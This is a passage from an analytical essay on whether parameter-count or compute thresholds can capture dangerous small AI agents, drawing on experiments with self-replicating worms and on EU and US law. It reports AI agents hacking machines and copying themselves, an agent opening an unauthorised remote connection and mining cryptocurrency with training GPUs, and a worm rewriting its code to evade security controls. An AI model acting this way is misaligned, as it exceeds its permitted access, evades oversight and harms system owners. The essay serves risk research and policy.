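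Individual attacks were much less reliable. The worm identified the flaw in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%, and it copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, combines these stages into an overall success rate of about 37% per attempt (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*). The worm spread anyway because its copies could keep trying. If attempts were independent, five at 37% each would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. They were evidently not independent, because some machines in the network resisted for the whole week.

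This weakens the link between time horizon and danger. The worm operated for seven days by repeating a much shorter task on one machine after another, which doesn't count as a seven-day task in METR's sense, and each failure set it back only a little. A model that would almost certainly fail at a week-long project can still do damage for a week if the work divides into short, independent pieces and nobody stops it from retrying.

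The worm relied heavily on its harness, which divided each attack into phases, limited what the model saw in each, kept notes outside the context, and supplied information about known flaws. The harness also forced the worm to abandon failing approaches, because the model otherwise kept repeating them, a pattern that resembles the self-conditioning found in controlled tests. The model used ready-made tools for the copying stage because it had made too many mistakes when writing the commands itself. Palisade's agent had to manage the copying on its own, so the 88% success rate isn't comparable with Palisade's figures.

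Guan and colleagues conclude that models of this size already make good enough decisions for serious attacks and mainly lack knowledge, which a harness can supply. Their records partly support this. Of the failed attempts to gain control, 66% failed because of faulty code or commands after the model had chosen a suitable approach, and 25% because it couldn't locate the flaw precisely. The worm also gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training, using published information that the harness retrieved. Retrieval therefore largely made up for missing knowledge when the information had been published, but the frequent faulty commands show that the model also had trouble carrying out its plans.

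The experiment used only one model, so it can't show how much a larger one would have gained from the same harness. The paper doesn't name the model but describes it as an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A compressed model with more than 100 billion parameters can also fit, so the model isn't necessarily small. The security expert Gary McGraw told Fortune (2026) that even smaller open-weight models are now good enough to direct a worm. The experiment supports this if "smaller" means that the model runs on a single GPU, but it doesn't establish how many parameters are enough.

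A second gap is in the evidence that the worm sustains itself on stolen computing power. In the main runs, all copies used a shared set of processors that the researchers provided, so the worm didn't have to install its own model to keep spreading. The researchers tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part of the cycle has therefore worked, but the seven-day results don't measure the whole cycle.

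As in Palisade's study, every machine was vulnerable and none had active defences. A real network would contain many machines with no usable flaw, and security staff who might notice the worm, which the researchers deliberately gave no means of hiding. The 62% figure measures how well the model attacks weak machines, and is weak evidence of how far such a worm would get in a well-run company.

### How small a model can be

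*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested models of many sizes on a narrower skill that didn't require breaking into anything. Each model was asked to write a program that could reproduce itself, which the paper calls a genome. An attempt counted as a success only if the program's copy could also produce a working copy.

Five leading models succeeded, as did two of the seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The other five failed, including Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8 27B. The last of these is the same size as Qwen3.6-27B and has a higher version number. Neither size nor a newer version guaranteed success within this range.

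None of the 18 models that the researchers ran on their own hardware succeeded. Those with up to 8 billion parameters had ten conversations each, so their failure is fairly convincing for this prompt, although a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten about a third of the time. The researchers had compressed these models to four bits per parameter, which can reduce accuracy.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* concludes that models small enough to run locally can't yet write what they need to replicate themselves. Whether that is true depends on the local machine, since Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded, can run on a single data-centre processor. It is safer to conclude that the smallest model to succeed had 27 billion parameters.

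The Fudan researchers' 14-billion-parameter models don't contradict this, because they had to copy an existing system rather than write a new self-copying program. The minimum size depends on how much work the harness or the researcher has already done. In Palisade's study, the smallest model to succeed also had 27 billion parameters in total, but Palisade tested nothing smaller.

The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Both open models are large, so the finding doesn't show how far behind a model with 30 billion parameters would be. It roughly indicates how soon an ability reaches people who can pay for a server with several processors. People with one processor get it later, but nobody has measured how much later on the same tasks.

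### Actions nobody asked for

In all these tests, people asked the models to do something harmful. An agent can also take a harmful action while doing ordinary work. The most detailed account of this in a small agent is Alibaba's *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of ROME, an agent built on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. ROME learned from more than a million recorded attempts at software and command-line tasks. It solves 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size.

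During the project, the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's records with the training software's logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the activity itself.

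In one case, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. In another, it used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task instructions didn't include either action, and neither was necessary to complete the tasks.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually means that an action helps an agent reach its goal, as getting more money or computing power would for almost any goal. But mining cryptocurrency would not have helped the agent pass a programming test, and the paper doesn't show that attempts with such actions earned higher rewards.

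A less dramatic explanation is that outcome rewards reinforce everything an agent did in a successful attempt, including irrelevant or harmful actions. A model that had seen mining scripts in its training text might run one by chance, and the reward would not discourage it. Malicious instructions hidden in the task material could also cause this behaviour, although the team's logs reportedly show the agent acting on its own initiative. Deciding between these explanations would require the transcripts and a count of how often the same actions occurred before reinforcement learning.

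It is also unclear how much the incidents show about the effect of model size. The account doesn't give the number of incidents or identify which version of which model caused them. An early version of ROME, the model the project trained, is the obvious candidate, but the team also ran other models to collect examples. Even if the agent was ROME, finding out whether a larger model would have behaved better or worse would require giving the same training to a model of another size.

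Guan and colleagues saw a milder example, in which the unrequested action served the assigned goal. Their worm wasn't told to improve its own code, but several times it rewrote parts of that code after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls on the simulated machines. For this reason, the researchers kept all their safeguards outside those machines, where the worm couldn't change them, and didn't rely on its own logs to measure its spread.

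The evidence is mixed on whether agents try to replicate without being told to, and most of it concerns large models. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and came under operational pressure. Air and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The difference suggests such attempts depend heavily on the situation. For example, an agent whose job is to keep a service running may treat making another copy as routine maintenance.

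After the incidents, Alibaba's team wrote tasks with hidden security traps, such as a programming job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. It paired them with example solutions that avoided the traps, and used these in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team had learned of the problem from the firewall, not from its training measurements. Someone who trains a small model on a rented machine may have no firewall that would alert them.

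## Whether a danger threshold can be stated in parameters

Regulators could ignore small models if agents below a certain size could do no serious harm. Palisade's experiment suggests that any such limit is below 27 billion parameters for one task, hacking a weak server and copying a model onto it. But the server had no defenders, and the researchers had planted its security flaw. A general threshold would need a broader definition of danger than success at this one task.

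### What a dangerous agent has to do

To be dangerous without human help, an agent has to finish a harmful task reliably, obtain computing power and survive attempts to stop it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses a similar list to define an AI system that could sustain itself, and adds the ability to change its methods when conditions change. Many harms require less of the agent. For example, a criminal who runs one on his own computer supplies the hardware and can help when it gets stuck.

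METR has studied a much more demanding case, rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves and operate outside anyone's control. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that the threat models of METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat acquiring resources as a separate ability from making copies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a METR estimate that replication requires an agent that can complete tasks lasting weeks. That was far beyond GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's estimates for the best closed models have since passed 16 hours. For a small model, even a one-hour horizon is plausible but unproven.

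Computing cost depends directly on model size. At one to two dollars an hour for an A100 processor, a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model costs roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to run. A trillion-parameter model needs at least seven of these processors, even at half a byte per parameter. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023. If agents captured 1% of that, they could pay to run about 1,700 to 3,300 copies of the small model for a year, or 240 to 470 of the large one. This assumes that both models are equally good at fraud, though the small one is probably worse.

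Even an agent with money may lack access to computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that models still could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. An agent that breaks into machines instead has to find ones with enough memory.

More parameters help an agent finish tasks and work alone, but make it harder for the agent to obtain enough computing power to run. Their effect on survival is less clear, because a larger model may be better at evading defenders while a smaller one can hide on more machines. A parameter threshold rests on the assumption that danger rises with size, which may not always be true for replication.

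### The thresholds now in law

The main AI laws set their thresholds in training compute rather than parameters. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its developer then has extra duties. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has that figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

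*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated because tens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models would leave small models even further below it.

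US state laws use a figure ten times as high. Since 1 January 2026, California's law has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state department must review the definitions every year, according to National Law Review.

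New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version also covered models trained to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Lawmakers dropped this provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). This matters because small agents are often first trained to imitate a stronger model. Illinois passed a law modelled on the other two in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

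There is no federal equivalent, and no federal statute so far overrides the state laws. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House, would use the same figure. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that one of its sponsors was rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive.

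### Where a 27-billion-parameter model falls

The approximation for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, shows how these thresholds apply to small models. For a dense model with 27 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, it gives

C ≈ 6 · (27 × 10⁹) · (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

This is 58% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the American one. The token count is assumed from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and may be different for Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's test. A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations and 620 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

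The table applies the same assumed token count to other sizes, using the active parameters in each case.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 3B | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6% |
| 122B | 10B | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| 27B | 27B | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| 1,000B | 32B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 69% |
| 72B | 72B | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 156% |

A compute threshold therefore cannot be converted into a single parameter count. Trained on this much text, a dense model crosses the EU threshold at about 46 billion parameters, while a trillion-parameter model with only 32 billion active per token stays below it.

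The reinforcement learning that turns a model into a capable agent adds very little to its total training compute. Pu and colleagues used about 2,690 GPU-hours to train their 14-billion-parameter AppWorld agent. Even at 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the run would have used less than 10²² operations, or about 0.3% of the base model's estimated training compute. The run more than tripled the agent's success rate.

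Whoever did such a run would also fall outside the EU's rules for model providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pu and colleagues' run used at most about a hundredth of that.

Some researchers have proposed much lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, and the strictest would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. If models are trained on 36 trillion tokens, this would rule out dense models larger than about 5 billion parameters. The same proposal would limit training after the initial run to 10²³ operations, which is at least ten times what Pu and colleagues used and would still allow someone to turn an existing small model into a specialised agent.

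### Puri's evidence that thresholds miss small models

Puri, a researcher at RAND, argues that rules aimed at high-compute models leave serious gaps for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each date and average score, he found the 25th percentile of the sizes of all models that had exceeded that score by that date. By this measure, the size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

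Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to these tests. The best average on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the trend shows how quickly small models reached a modest standard on mostly short questions.

Puri then estimated how much computing power four kinds of harm would require, based on real cases:

- **Email fraud.** A language model writes about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. The model for this was a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
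- **Disinformation.** A model writes as many posts as the 13,000 automated accounts that published about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
- **Voice cloning.** Three models work together to hold a telephone conversation in a copied voice.
- **Sexual extortion.** An image model produces about 100,000 fake nude pictures of real people.

He measured the work on a V100, an older data-centre processor, and varied the number and length of the outputs. He then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work he had missed. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could still handle any of the campaigns.

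These figures suggest that a lack of computing power would not stop such a campaign, but they don't establish that it would succeed. Puri says it is "not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough, though he cites human experiments in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another experiment, people identified fake faces generated by a model with fewer than a billion parameters only about 60% of the time.

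The simulated campaigns also demand little persistence from the model, because writing 65,000 posts is a short task repeated 65,000 times, which METR would not count as a long task. A model may need a few billion parameters or fewer to cause harms of this kind. The evidence on step horizons and self-conditioning applies mostly to other harms, in which one mistake can ruin a long series of steps.

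Puri considers lowering compute limits but concludes that this would disrupt ordinary business and research. He says that all five legitimate workloads he examined need more computing than any of the campaigns. This looks wrong for some of the workloads. At two operations per parameter per token, the disinformation campaign would take between 10,000 trillion and 600,000 trillion operations, whereas his table gives 10 to 100 trillion for a day of call-centre transcription. But training a recommendation system takes at least a million trillion operations, so a limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would still block a good deal of normal work.

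### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly agree that they are crude. But they argue that a regulator needs to know which models to examine before anyone can test them, and that training compute is one of the few things a developer can estimate in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this argument and adds that capability tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes using these tests to adjust the threshold over time.

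A high threshold also exempts most developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the risk a regulator cares about and what anyone can measure. The compromise is reasonable if the aim is to find the models most likely to have new abilities, because the first model to acquire an ability will usually be a large one.

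The difficulty with a threshold comes later, when models below it gain the dangerous ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the legal thresholds are fixed while the compute used for leading models doubles about every six months, and that developers can get around them through distillation and fine-tuning. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore accepts thresholds only as a preliminary screen. It also finds that existing laws impose no duties based on the compute a model uses after training, when an agent does its work.

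The main alternative to a parameter threshold is to test what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes existing safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger controls. Testing measures these capabilities directly, but it requires expertise, and the tests go out of date. Puri also warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

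Small open-weight models pose a further problem because anyone can retrain them after the test. For example, a regulator who tested Wu and colleagues' travel agents only before training would have seen almost no successes at any size. A meaningful test of an open-weight model has to include a serious attempt to train it for the dangerous task. Such an attempt is expensive, so it makes sense to screen models first, but with a measure that tracks agent ability more closely than training compute does.

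### The case for a low threshold

An attacker doesn't need a generally capable agent. The training results suggest that a small model can become good at one kind of task. Reinforcement learning needs results that software can check automatically, and a break-in or a working copy is easy to check. Air and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so training could raise the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B. At that rate, by the formula for signal coverage, about 96% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. A forum post, *algorithmic perfection*, raises the concern that a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the purpose, could spread across the internet like the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000.

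Small models are also cheap to copy. At 4 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes:

27 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB

A 24-gigabyte gaming card can hold this and a fairly long context, whereas the same model at 16 bits would take 54 gigabytes.

Running many copies can make up for low reliability, as it did for Guan and colleagues' worm. At a 5% success rate, 45 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. This doesn't work if the first failure alerts the defenders, or if all the copies fail for the same reason.

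A model size that is safe today may not stay safe for long. If small models have a one-hour time horizon now, that horizon would have to double a little over five times to reach 40 hours. At the rates METR measured for leading models, this would take between 1.6 and 2.9 years. Nobody has measured the rate for small models, but even if they improved much more slowly, a threshold in parameters would need regular revision.

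### The case for a high threshold

A small model trained for one task may be of little use when conditions change. Even T1, which is not small, gained much less on long command-line tasks than on shorter ones. Real networks differ from one another far more than the tasks in a benchmark do, and their owners keep changing them. An attacker could retrain the model for each new obstacle, but a fully autonomous agent would have to work without that human help.

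Long tasks remain a more basic obstacle. *algorithmic perfection* takes METR's requirement for rogue replication to be a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours. The chance that an agent with a one-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task depends enormously on how success falls as tasks get longer:

| Assumed curve | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard (half-life) | about 1 in a trillion |
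| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | about 1 in 570 |
| METR's logistic curve with β = 0.6 | about 1 in 10 |

All three curves give the agent an even chance on a one-hour task. If the first is right, no realistic number of copies would help. If the second is right, a few thousand independent attempts would probably produce a success. The third is less alarming than it looks, because the model may always succeed on a tenth of such tasks and always fail on the rest, so retrying would not help. Measurements near the one-hour mark can't distinguish the curves. The argument from unreliability is therefore strong for work that an agent must complete in an unbroken sequence, but weak for work it can divide up and retry.

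Defenders can also use AI, and their models can be better than the attackers'. A software company can pay for the strongest closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them with a small open-weight model. Each repair protects every customer who installs it. As closed models improve, the model size an attacker needs could rise even while small models become more capable.

This protection will be uneven. Puri notes that many organisations lack the money or staff for such defences, and that in some fields defence is much harder than attack. The case for a high threshold depends most on defence, but this is its least tested part, because neither laboratory experiment on hacking included active defenders.

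### Why the 2026 breaches set no bound

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the EU's technology policy, has since cited incidents of this kind in arguing for an international agreement on AI safety, according to Uuk.

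These breaches are better evidence of real-world danger than any test with planted flaws, but they are almost no help in determining how large a dangerous agent must be, because most of the agents ran on closed models whose parameter counts the companies don't disclose. An incident can lower the estimate of how many parameters are enough only if the model's parameter count is known.

The absence of small models from these incidents is equally uninformative, because the companies were testing their own most capable models, with many agents and plenty of computing power. No comparable group was running a 27-billion-parameter model under the same conditions, and a criminal who did so probably wouldn't publish the results.

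### Evidence that would change the estimate

The clearest evidence for a lower threshold would be an agent with 32 billion parameters or fewer that breaks into ordinary machines with no planted flaws, installs itself and keeps operating while a security team tries to remove it. Smaller advances would also count, such as an 8-billion-parameter model that completes Palisade's task after reinforcement learning, or a small agent that earns enough money to rent its own hardware. If a small model succeeded half the time on METR tasks that take people several days, the argument that small models are too unreliable to be dangerous would be much weaker.

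The strongest evidence for a high threshold would be that small models stopped improving at an attack while larger models, trained just as thoroughly for it, went on to beat defended networks. Evidence that small agents fail when the type of flaw changes would also support a high threshold, as would evidence that defenders with a stronger model stop nearly all small agents at a cost ordinary organisations can afford. Researchers would need to repeat the defence tests with each new generation of small models.
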